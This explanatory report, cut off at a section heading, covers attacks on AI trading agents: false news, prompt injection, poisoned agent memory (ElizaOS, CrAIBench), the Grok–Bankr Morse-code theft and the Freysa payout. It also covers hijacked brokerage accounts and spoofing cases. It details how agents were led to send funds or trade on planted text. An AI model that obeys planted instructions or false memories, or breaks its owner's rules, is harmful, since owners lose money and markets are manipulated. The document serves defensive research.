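Researchers fooled stock-prediction models before trading agents were common. In 2022, Xie, Wang and colleagues misled three such models by adding one slightly altered copy of a real tweet (*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*). Five newer experiments target systems that also trade, and the attacker's level of access varies widely among them.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added hostile social media posts to the material a team of agents read. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a tenth of the news articles that such a team received. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) edited headlines in ways a human reader could not see. A dishonest editor or someone intercepting a news feed could make the same edits. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025)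 replaced the news and social media posts an agent received about certain stocks.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the attack for which the outsider needs the most access. The software made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or reversing a cause. It also edited the agent's own instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence, and chose its next changes based on the agent's past reactions.

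| Experiment | Market | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | 15 US stocks | Any change in action or order size | 62% of decisions |
| Liu and colleagues | Bitcoin, 60 days in 2023 | Any change in action | 27% of decisions |
| Na and colleagues | Bitcoin and four large US stocks, early 2026 | A change to the action the attacker wanted | 19% for buying, 22% for selling |
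| Rizvani and colleagues | Ten large US stocks over 14 months | Final return after one day of edited headlines | 3 to 4 percentage points lower on average |
| Yan and colleagues | About 100 large US stocks over one month | Final return | 5.3%, against 11.6% with real news |
| Sua and colleagues | Apple in November 2021 | Forecasts and final return | Return 0.6 to 4.4 points lower |

The success rates differ more than the underlying results do. Na and colleagues required the agent to take the exact action they wanted, and counted only days when it would otherwise have done something else. They also attacked teams of agents. When they attacked a single agent using GPT-4.1 instead, they made it buy 70% of the time. That figure averages false news with two other kinds of attack, but it suggests that much of the gap with Wang and Saxena's results comes from testing a team instead of one agent.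 Liu and colleagues used subtler falsehoods, and their 27% success rate is only 16 days out of 60, or 14 without the edits to the agent's instructions.

Researchers have reached different results on whether planted instructions work as well as false news. In the team of agents that Na and colleagues attacked, instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded 24% to 30% of the time, slightly more often than false news, although the difference could be due to chance. Wang and Saxena found false information more than four times as effective as planted instructions, possibly because many of Wang and Saxena's instructions came from general-purpose attacks that tell a model to abandon its task, while Na and colleagues wrote theirs to produce a particular trade. Wang and Saxena's result therefore doesn't show that trading agents are generally safe from prompt injection.

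The experiments also differ on how much false material is needed. When Na and colleagues raised the false share of the news from 10% to 80%, the success rate in causing purchases rose only from 19% to 31%. In Sua and colleagues' Apple experiment, the loss grew from 0.6 to 4.4 points as the share of hostile posts rose from 15% to 75%. Posts with a random mix of good and bad views did no consistent harm. Apparently, a single specific claim can have the same effect as many vague complaints.

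Lost returns are a poor measure of how well an attack steers an agent. In the Bitcoin experiment, three weaker attacks raised the agent's return, in one case from 24% to 53%. Rizvani and colleagues cut the final return by 17.7 points when they edited Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, but raised it by 4.6 points when they edited Nvidia headlines the next day. Changing one trade changes how much money is available for all later trades, so the final return depends heavily on what the market happens to do. A manipulator needs the victim to buy at a particular time, whether or not the victim loses money over 14 months.

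Rizvani and colleagues tested two edits to headlines. Replacing letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet stopped the program from recognising the company in 99% of headlines. Making the program miss news this way might prevent a purchase but is an unreliable way to cause one. Adding hidden text about losses and layoffs reversed the program's reading of 66% of headlines. Similar text with good news might cause purchases, but the researchers did not test that.

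Yan and colleagues compared an agent that chose its own tools with one that followed fixed steps. They conclude that the fixed steps limited the damage from false news, since the fixed-step agent still earned 5.8%, which they describe as close to its normal result. But elsewhere in the paper its normal return is only about 0.9%, so the false news may have changed its trading more than they suggest. The fixed-step agent did spread its money more widely. It never had more than 19% in one stock, while the other agent reached 77% with false news and almost 80% with real news. A manipulator gets more buying from each false report when an agent puts most of its money into one stock.

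False data can work as well as false stories. Yan and colleagues replaced the service that supplied prices to an agent with one that reported Microsoft and Apple shares down about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the shares, then sold everything when the service reported a rebound the next day. An outsider would need control of the data service to do this, which is much harder than publishing a post. Smaller changes may also affect an agent's decisions. According to Wang and Saxena, Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, shifted the prices that AI agents set for goods by changing how market figures were formatted or ordered, without changing the figures.

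### What tests on large stocks show about thin ones

Like Wang and Saxena's test, the other five experiments replayed historical prices, so none of them shows whether the agents' orders would move a price. Almost all of them also used heavily traded, widely covered assets.

An agent may be easier to steer in a thinly traded stock. A false report about Apple appears among dozens of true ones, while a small mining company may have had no news for months. The share price is also less useful as a check. If police had really arrested Apple's chief executive, its shares would have moved within seconds, but a stock that has not traded for an hour gives no such clue. If the speculator who planted false good news has just been buying the stock, the rising price may seem to confirm her story. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4's reading of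 headlines predicted price moves especially well for smaller stocks, so an agent has good reason to take their headlines seriously.

But an agent might equally distrust a dramatic claim about an unfamiliar company, or have orders from its owner to avoid tiny companies. Na and colleagues acknowledge that their five heavily covered assets may not represent thinly covered ones. The success rates on large stocks could therefore be too high or too low for small ones.

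*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulated exchange where orders affected prices. One program traded according to the mood of social media posts, and a second program both traded and controlled posts in the first one's feed. The second program, whose only goal was to maximise its rewards, learned to use the posts to move prices and earn more. The first program was a simple one that scored the mood of each post, so it was probably easier to fool than an agent that can compare a claim with other evidence.

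### Defences inside the agent

In their earlier review of 15 academic trading agents, Wang and Saxena found none that both checked where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage. Many developers would start with a simpler filter that blocks suspicious items, which can catch some attacks. Software can remove hidden text and replace lookalike letters before a headline reaches the model, and existing filters check for instructions aimed at the model.

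A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish a well-written false report from a true one. "Police arrested the chief executive last night" is the same sentence whether or not it happened. If true and false reports have the same wording, a filter that blocks 90% of the false ones also blocks 90% of the true ones. Blocking urgent reports that cite officials would have stopped Wang and Saxena's most effective attack, but it would also have kept much of the most important news from the agent. A useful test of a defence must therefore measure how much genuine news it blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

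Comparing a report with other information can make an agent harder to mislead. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar ones in the past. Attacks then succeeded on 11 days instead of 16. In a thin market, however, a manipulator may be able to influence the recent prices too.

#### Teams of agents

Another approach is to divide the decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, with 200 attacks on each:

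| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

Debate failed because all three analysts had read the same false report. They repeated it to one another, and the trader saw what looked like agreement. In the aggregating design, one analyst looked at the company's finances, one at technical indicators and one at investor mood. The aggregator compared their reports and gave the trader a cautious summary. The false story still appeared in the analysts' or aggregator's output every time, but the trader usually did not act on it.

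The 9% figure is encouraging, but a trader that ignores all dramatic news would also score well. Without the false report, the single agent and the aggregating team each traded only one of the eight stocks. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the team would still act on news of a real arrest.

In two other experiments, combining several agents' views gave partial protection. Sua and colleagues had one agent look only for reasons to buy Apple and another only for reasons to sell, with a third combining their views. When 75% of the posts were hostile, this cut the loss from 4.4 points to 1.3. Na and colleagues tested a majority vote among three analysts, one of whom read false news. The vote almost always prevented an unwanted sale, but the attack still caused a purchase 44% of the time, often because another analyst already wanted to buy and the misled one supplied the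 second vote. With two misled analysts, the attack caused a purchase 69% of the time.

Changing the model can also undo the benefit. Na and colleagues let analysts revise their reports after reading each other's. With GPT-4.1, false good news led to a purchase 14% of the time, the lowest rate of the four designs. With a Qwen model, the same design had the highest rate, 85%, although that figure comes from only 48 cases. Developers would have to test the particular team they plan to use.

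#### Confirmation, signatures and limits

An agent could wait to act on a report until an independent source confirms it. The sources must be independent, since Wang and Saxena changed 62% of decisions by inventing agreement among several sources. Counting outlets would not have exposed the Emulex hoax, because several news services repeated the same fake release. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* describes a system that merges related stories into one summary, so that a story does not gain influence by being repeated. *TrustTrade* proposes that agents score the credibility of different reports and rely on those that agree. However, its aim was to make decisions steadier, and reports that copy the same falsehood can also agree.

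Comparing sources adds at least one more step before the agent can trade, and a second outlet may take minutes or hours to confirm a true story. Waiting a few hours matters little to an owner who plans to hold shares for years, but an owner who wants to buy before other investors react loses most of the benefit of trading on the news and may end up buying after the price has risen.

Agents could also act only on statements that a company has signed or filed with the regulator. This would have stopped Jakob's press release from fooling them, but it is slow because American companies generally have four business days to report events such as a chief executive's departure. Agents would also miss true rumours and hostile investigations by journalists, since no company signs those about itself. A signature proves who published a statement but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The false White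 House tweet, for example, came from the Associated Press's real account. Wang and Saxena note that a general system for signing such news does not yet exist.

Limiting how much an agent can spend on an unconfirmed report would slow it less, because it could buy a little immediately and more after confirmation. Wang and Saxena recommend this but have not tested it. In the earlier example of a small token pool, about 33 agents with $1,500 each could do the necessary buying. If each could spend only 5% of its account, or $75, the outsider would need to mislead more than 530 agents.

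## Planted instructions, altered memory and hijacked accounts

An attacker can use prompt injection to instruct an agent to trade, rather than using false news to give it a reason to. For instance, the attacker might add a line to a web page instructing any AI agent that reads it to buy a certain token. Such instructions changed only 14% of the decisions of Wang and Saxena's stock-trading agent, but other agents have followed them much more often. In May 2026, a thief used one to take a six-figure sum.

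### How a model mistakes text for an instruction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe what an agent has in front of it at step t as

h_t = {x, o₁, a₁, …, o_t}

Here x is the owner's request, each o is something the agent has read, and each a is an action it has taken. The model chooses its next action based on the whole record. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of posts about mining companies, and one post tells AI agents to buy a particular company's shares. Both requests are in the record, and the model has no reliable way to treat only the owner's request as an instruction.

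Developers can label the parts of the record and train the model to give outside text less authority. This helps, but the labels are only more text for the model to interpret. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model doesn't have this separation because it receives instructions and data through the same input. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in outside text, because owners ask for things like following the steps on a broker's help page.

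### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents save past conversations and reuse parts of them as context for later tasks. A false entry in this memory can therefore go unnoticed until someone makes a request that it affects.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building cryptocurrency agents. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million. The Princeton-led team began with an ordinary prompt injection. They gave an agent an X account and a wallet, then replied to it on X with a request to send 0.001 ether, about two dollars, to an outsider's address. The agent sent the ether, first on a test network and then with real money.

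The team stopped this attack by putting tags around outside text and telling the model to treat anything inside them as data. But the tags failed if the bot's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. With that transfer in its history, the model no longer treated a similar request as suspicious.

ElizaOS keeps one history for all of a bot's users and platforms, so the researchers next tried writing a false history. On the chat service Discord, they posted a message that imitated the bot's records. It appeared to show an administrator changing the address for all future transfers, and the bot agreeing. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only that question but saved the entire message. When a user on X later asked it to send some test currency to one address, it sent the currency to the one in the false record instead.

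The user on X had done nothing wrong and could not have seen the message on Discord. The user's request contained no hidden instructions, so checking it for them would not have helped.

The same method could change what an agent buys. In the 2026 conference version of the study, Patlan and colleagues give an example of a false entry that makes a bot copy another trader's positions with 50 times leverage, using borrowed money to make each position 50 times larger. They don't say how these trades would affect prices.

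A manipulator who used altered memory for a pump-and-dump would face two difficulties. She needs many agents to buy at about the same time, but a false entry takes effect only when each agent's owner next makes a suitable request. She also has to get the entry saved, which is easy with a bot that talks to strangers and keeps one memory for all of them. With a retail customer's private agent, she would have to plant the entry in something the agent reads and hope the agent saves it.

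### Results on CrAIBench

To measure these attacks, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 cryptocurrency tasks with 685 attack cases. The tasks include transfers, trades and votes on how to run blockchain projects. The software checks whether the agent changed the simulated accounts in the way the attacker wanted. In one trading case, the planted text is an instruction to buy a token called PHISH instead of ether, supposedly because of the owner's security policy. If many real agents followed such an instruction, their trades would be induced orders.

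The researchers tested four models with three sets of standing instructions. All three marked outside text as data. One added a detailed security warning, and another told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. These are the attack success rates on multi-step trading tasks, as Patlan and colleagues reported them:

| Model | Where the text was planted | Basic instructions | Security warning | Confirmation required |
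|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Tool results | 58% | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Memory | 95% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Tool results | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Memory | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Tool results | 75% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Memory | 79% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Tool results | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory | 74% | 57% | 36% |

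Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four models, resisted almost every instruction planted in tool results. It still followed most false memories unless it had to ask for confirmation. False memories succeeded against it 55% of the time across all tasks and all three sets of instructions.

The test may exaggerate the difference between the two attacks. In a sample log, the false memory appears in the part of the input meant for the user's messages, which developers train models to give more weight than a tool's output. An agent that kept its memories in a less trusted part of the input might resist false memories better.

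The confirmation rule was less effective than it looks, because an agent that does almost nothing for its owner won't do much for an attacker either. With no attack under way, GPT-4o finished 68 of the 78 trading tasks under the basic instructions but only 11 when it had to ask for confirmation. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 68 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 dropped less, from 74 to 61. Asking for confirmation also fails if the question already contains the attacker's choice. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article for Princeton's AI laboratory, d'Oleire Uquillas describes agents that asked for permission but still filled in the attacker's address.

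Patlan and colleagues also tried three programs that detect prompt injections. The best missed about half of the false memories. Another, DataSentinel, hardly reduced the attacks' success rate and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that these programs look for commands, whereas a false memory looks like a record of something the agent has already agreed to.

Training the model worked much better. The team trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories added, along with 3,000 ordinary requests. The success rate of false memories fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or about two of 121 cases, and the model did slightly better on ordinary tasks. But the test used only simple, single-step tasks, and the attacks resembled those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different style.

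### Newer tests on shopping agents

StakeBench, the test in the study by Wang and colleagues, covers online shopping, the closest activity to trading among the recent measurements. The agents used a working copy of an online shop. In the main test, the attacker could post only what a real reviewer or seller could, such as a review, a rating or a product description. The researchers paired each of two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran 264 attack cases three times on each of the four pairings, for a total of 3,168 runs.

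Text planted in the shop succeeded between 42% and 69% of the time, depending on the combination of model and agent software. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse, so a broker couldn't judge how safe a customer's agent is just by knowing which model it runs.

The planted text worked best when its instructions were close to what the owner wanted. Text promoting another product of the same type succeeded 71% of the time against BrowserUse and 79% against NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% for a product of a different type. The agents usually finished the owner's task too, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. By analogy, someone promoting a small mining stock would do best to target agents already looking for small mining stocks, because their owners would find the purchase plausible.

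Some agents compared the planted text with other information on the page. When a hostile review carried a rating that contradicted it, GPT-5's compliance fell from 56% to 19%, while Gemini's stayed at 86%. This comparison offers little protection because the reviewer also chooses the rating. In a small test with pictures, the researchers added false promotional claims to the image of one pack of soft drinks, and the agents' preference for that pack rose from 10% to 77%.

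Wang and colleagues argue that better agents could be in more danger. BrowserUse followed planted purchase instructions in 71% of complete shopping tasks, but in 97% of runs that began at the planted text. The difference came from runs in which the agent made a mistake before reaching the text, and a more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes. The argument holds only if the more capable agent is no better at resisting the text, and the CrAIBench results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggest that developers can improve resistance a great deal. Developers have not eliminated the problem, however. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and one attack used poisoned memory.

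### Grok, Bankr and 3 billion tokens

Grok is a chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X. Bankr's bot lets people create and trade tokens by posting on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account replies to strangers all day, so a stranger who could influence a reply might be able to spend the money in Grok's wallet.

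On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created it through Clanker, a program that also opens a pool where people can trade the token. According to Peaster's *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025), the total value of all DRB reached $38 million within three days, then fell. Clanker gives a token's creator part of the fee on each trade, and this money went to Grok's wallet. ForkLog (2025) put the fees at $270,000 after three days. Such pools usually collect fees in both traded assets, which is probably how the wallet came to hold billions of DRB.

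Strangers could unlock features for Grok's account as well as control its replies. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) explains that an account then needed 5 million Bankr tokens to create a new token. Grok's wallet did not have enough, so somebody sent them. Users then got Grok to name 16 more tokens, hoping to profit from its fame.

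Later on 7 March, a user prompted Grok to send away about 4 ether of its fees. Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok. But the company left this protection out when it rewrote its software.

#### The transfer of 4 May 2026

The attacker deleted the message that started the transfer, so reporters had to reconstruct what happened from other posts and the blockchain. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked its full transfer functions. As in 2025, an outsider could expand what the wallet could do by sending it a gift.

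The attacker then posted a message to Grok that included Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok translated it and published the result, a plain English request for Bankr's bot to send the tokens. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's controller and transferred 3 billion DRB. Most estimates put their value between $155,000 and $200,000.

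Grok had only translated a message, and it held no keys. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* summarises an analysis by the security company SlowMist, which blamed Bankr for turning Grok's words directly into a transfer without checking who wanted it.

The attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them almost at once, which lowered the price. Crypto News Live's *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026), an anonymous blog post, puts the drop at 15% to 20%, while other reports put it at about 40%. Either way, the thief received less than the tokens were worth before the sale. In a constant-product pool, a seller who pushes the price down by 40% receives on average √0.6, or about 77%, of the starting price, so tokens worth $174,000 at the start would have sold for about $135,000. With a 20% drop, they would have sold for about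 $156,000.

Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, announced that 80% of the funds had come back. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a range of 80% to 88%, paid in ether and a digital dollar. Some reports describe the rest as an informal reward for exposing the flaw. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account, calling the case outright theft and saying that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

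The case was a theft carried out by prompt injection. No published account identifies anyone who profited from the change in DRB's price, although someone who had bet on a fall beforehand could have. A very similar message might have caused an induced order instead, because Bankr's bot also makes purchases on request. According to ForkLog, the bot's developer showed this in 2025 by posting a message that made it buy $300 of DRB. If the attacker had owned another token and got the wallet to swap its DRB for that token, even $135,000 of buying in a pool holding $100,000 would have raised the token's price more than fivefold.

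A list of approved recipients would block a transfer to a thief, but it would not have prevented that version, because a purchase sends the new tokens to the owner's own wallet. CryptoSlate recommends such a list, enforced by ordinary code outside the model, as do Patlan and colleagues. A spending limit, a list of approved tokens or an approval step would apply to both transfers and purchases. Bankr has restored a stricter block on Grok and lets account owners turn off trading through replies on X.

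### AIXBT and Freysa

A theft from AIXBT, an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrencies, often comes up in discussions of manipulated agents. In March 2025, an intruder got into its operators' control panel and queued two replies that made the agent send away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. The operators stressed that nobody had fooled the model. The price of AIXBT's own token dropped afterwards, but there is no public evidence that the thief had bet on the drop.

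Freysa was a public contest in November 2024. Its developers gave an AI agent a pot of money, told it never to pay anything out, and charged people a rising fee for each attempt to get it to pay. The 482nd attempt succeeded by telling the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and the winner collected about $47,000. The organisers had invited the attempts, so this was not theft, and it involved no trade or market price. But it showed that an outsider can get an agent to break a firm rule in its instructions by misdescribing what an action does.

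### Manipulation through hijacked brokerage accounts

All these incidents ended with someone receiving assets from a wallet. The closest proven precedents for outsiders profiting from trades in other people's accounts come from ordinary stockbroking. In these cases, the intruder buys a stock, usually a thinly traded one. He then logs in to strangers' accounts with stolen passwords, uses their money to buy the same stock at rising prices, and sells his own shares into that demand.

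In *SEC v. Marimuthu*, filed in March 2007, the SEC accused three men operating from India and Thailand of using hijacked accounts to manipulate 14 securities in the second half of 2006. The accounts belonged to at least 60 customers of nine brokers. The SEC matched the men's own trades with unauthorised purchases of the same securities. It calculated that the men had made at least $121,500 and the brokers had lost about $875,000. American prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and courts sentenced Thirugnanam Ramanathan to two years in prison and Jaisankar Marimuthu to 81 months.

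*SEC v. Nagaicevs*, filed in January 2012, involved a larger scheme. The SEC accused Igors Nagaicevs, a trader in Latvia, of manipulating more than 100 stocks on over 150 occasions in 14 months. He used hijacked accounts to buy and to sell, so he could profit from falls as well as rises. The SEC put his gains at more than $850,000 and the harm to brokers' customers at more than $2 million. He avoided opening an account with an American broker by trading through firms that gave him anonymous access to the market. The SEC also brought proceedings against four of those firms and eight of their executives.

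The intruders in both cases collected less than half of what the victims lost. Marimuthu's group made about 14 cents for each dollar of losses, and Nagaicevs made about 40 cents. Other people who happened to sell during the rise would have received much of the rest.

The largest known wave of account hijackings hit Japan in 2025. Criminals stole passwords through fake broker websites and malware, sold the shares in customers' accounts, and used the proceeds to buy thinly traded Japanese and foreign stocks. Customers found out when they logged in and saw shares in companies they had never heard of. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted more than 7,000 unauthorised trades in the first half of the year, worth about ¥570 billion, or almost $4 billion. That total includes both sales and purchases, so it is much larger than the victims' losses or the criminals' profits.

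Rakuten Securities, one of the affected brokers, stopped accepting buy orders for hundreds of Chinese stocks. Brokers began requiring a second proof of identity at login, and the number of cases had dropped sharply by June. The large brokers agreed to compensate customers, at least in part. In November 2025, Tokyo police arrested two Chinese men on suspicion of using hijacked accounts to manipulate a stock.

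### Stolen logins and borrowed permission

Someone who steers an agent never logs in as the owner. The agent trades through a connection the owner authorised, using money the owner set aside for it. A second identity check, which helped so much in Japan, makes no difference because the owner has already completed it. The broker sees no unfamiliar device or foreign login, and shares in an unknown small company look less odd if the owner asked the agent to find one.

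A hijacker has more control than someone who steers an agent with planted text. He chooses the stock, price and minute of each order, and he can sell everything else in the account to pay for it. The person steering an agent depends on how a model reacts to her text, and on Robinhood she could reach only the money and shares in the separate agent account. But a hijacker needs a working password for every account he uses, whereas one planted message can reach every agent that reads the page.

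A customer whose account was hijacked can truthfully tell the broker that she did not authorise the trade. An owner whose agent followed a stranger's instructions did authorise the agent to trade, so she may have to argue that tricking a computer counts as deception in law.

An intruder could also combine the two methods by taking over the AI application instead of the brokerage account. He could then type instructions as the owner, much as the AIXBT intruder did from the operators' control panel, and the application would send the orders through a connection the broker already trusted.

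## Baiting trading programs with real orders

An outsider can steer a trading program without planting any text. If she knows how the program responds to prices and orders, she can place trades that trigger the response, then buy from it or sell to it at the resulting price. The main court cases concern programs with fixed rules, not language models. Judges and regulators have disagreed about whether this is manipulation or just skillful trading against a poorly designed program.

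### Timber Hill's quoting program

In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other separately noticed that a program trading a few rarely traded shares on the Oslo exchange moved its buying and selling prices after every trade, regardless of the trade's size. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The program, run by Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers, offered both to buy and to sell the shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices.

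Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) describes the traders' method in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). They bought a large block of shares from the program at its normal price. Then they made several small purchases, and the program raised its buying and selling prices after each one. Once its buying price was high enough, they sold everything back.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade.

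| Trader's step | Shares | Price paid or received | Program's buying price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a block | 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Makes six small purchases | 60 | 100.5 to 103 | 102.5 |
| Sells half | 530 | 102.5 | 102 |
| Sells the rest | 530 | 102 | 101.5 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner and receives 108,385, a profit of 2,280 before commission. In Kyle's model and in a constant-product pool, traders cannot profit this way from their own price impact, because the price change depends on the amount traded. But Timber Hill's program moved the price as far for a purchase of ten shares as for a purchase of a thousand.

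The two men also did the reverse, pushing the price down with small sales before buying back. They had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else traded and broke the pattern. Prosecutors counted 72 occasions between November 2007 and March 2008. Before costs, one man made 243,000 kroner and the other about 156,000, which together is roughly 5,500 kroner per occasion. On 14 March 2008, one of the shares became so volatile that the exchange paused trading in it.

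A district court convicted both men in October 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated most of their gains. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of market manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand, because the men wanted to create a price swing and had no interest in owning more shares. The resulting price was artificial. It made no difference that the trades were real, that some lost money, or that the false price lasted only minutes.

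The majority nevertheless decided, with some doubt, that Parliament had not meant to punish conduct like this. Expert witnesses had testified that people in the market generally accepted it. The men were small traders who had told nobody anything false. They usually bought less than the program was offering, so other traders had little reason to conclude that the shares were worth more. Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices this way, which made the market work better. The majority also thought a firm might reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents. These judges were uneasy about making it a crime for other investors to adapt to a rule the firm itself had programmed.

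The dissenting judges saw no legitimate purpose in the trades, because the men had moved the price only to profit from it. A human trader who kept losing money this way would soon stop, but a program carries on until its owner notices, so the artificial prices recurred for months. The men could have reported the flaw to the regulator once they found it. The dissenters also doubted that only Timber Hill was affected. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR, a Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

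Larsen argued in his defense that the system was so flawed that any rational investor could have done the same. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing* quotes a financial reporter who called the prosecution one of the most unpopular he had seen in Norway.

### Paul Walter's bond quotes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took a harsher view of a similar tactic. In the summer of 2014, Paul Walter traded Dutch government bonds for Bank of America Merrill Lynch on BrokerTec, an anonymous electronic market for dealers. Some dealers had to keep quoting prices there, and did so with programs that followed the best price on the screen. When someone posted a higher bid, these programs raised their own bids to just below it.

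The FCA's *Final Notice* (2017) describes 12 occasions on which Walter took advantage of this. When he wanted to sell, he posted the highest bid in the market, for the smallest amount BrokerTec allowed, €2 million of bonds. The programs raised their bids, and he sometimes raised his own again to draw them higher. Then he sold to them, usually more than he had been bidding for, and cancelled his bid. BrokerTec's system stops traders from dealing with themselves, so his sale skipped his own bid and went to the programs just behind it.

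On 3 July, for example, Walter raised his bid to €143.323, and within about a second two firms had moved theirs to €143.318 and €143.313. He sold them €8 million of bonds and withdrew his bid less than two seconds later. The FCA calculated that the tactic earned an extra €7,080. On one of the 12 occasions he wanted to buy, so he posted a low offer and bought from the firms that followed it down. Altogether he made €22,000 for the bank and apparently nothing for himself. The FCA fined him £60,090, a fifth of his annual income from the job.

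The FCA reasoned that a bid signals that someone wants to buy, but Walter wanted to sell. Walter replied that his bids were genuine because anyone could have accepted them, as other traders did twice. The FCA agreed that he had taken this risk and did not accuse him of spoofing. But it found that he had kept his bids small to limit the risk, and had not wanted anyone to accept them.

Walter couldn't remember the trades. He suggested he had been building a large position in small steps, and had sold to the programs to stop them from following him. The FCA rejected this explanation because his records showed no such position, and each of these trades had brought his holdings closer to zero.

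Some people who looked at the trades saw nothing wrong with them. The bank's internal inquiry cleared Walter, although it knew of only three of the trades. The dealer who had complained to BrokerTec seems to have found the episode irritating but not serious, and the FCA's own expert at first thought it was not manipulation. The FCA alleged deliberate market abuse in its *Warning Notice Statement 17/1*, but finally found Walter negligent. He had meant to mislead others about whether he was buying or selling, without realising that this counted as abuse. That was enough for a fine, because the British rule he broke did not require intent.

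### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, placed large orders that he rarely intended to have filled. In 2011 he commissioned software to place a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. Many trading programs treat a large volume of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise, and the programmer testified that the software was meant to make such programs react.

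The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes a trade in which Coscia's software offered five copper contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at three rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and bought the five contracts. The software immediately displayed orders to sell 184 contracts and bought five back at a price one step lower. It cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and earned about $60. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million in ten weeks.

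Coscia's lawyers argued that every order was real, because anyone quick enough could have accepted it. Prosecutors pointed out that his software was designed to cancel the large orders milliseconds after placing them, or as soon as one began to fill. The programmer recalled that Coscia had asked for something to act "like a decoy". On one exchange, 52% of his small orders led to a trade, compared with 0.5% of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

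The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017. Traders had worried that the law against spoofing would catch ordinary orders, since professionals cancel most of what they place. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains how the court distinguished spoofing from ordinary orders. A trader may plan to cancel an order if certain things happen, provided she designed it to be filled if they don't.

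Coscia's victims included some of the most sophisticated trading firms in the world. A Citadel witness said the firm lost $480 to him in 0.4 seconds, and the head of XTX Markets put his firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The appeal court upheld Coscia's conviction even though these firms could have written programs that paid less attention to large orders. In August 2025 the same court went further in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, who had argued that a spoof order misrepresents nothing essential about the bargain. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the court disagreed and treated spoofing as a scheme to defraud.

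### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the sandwich bots

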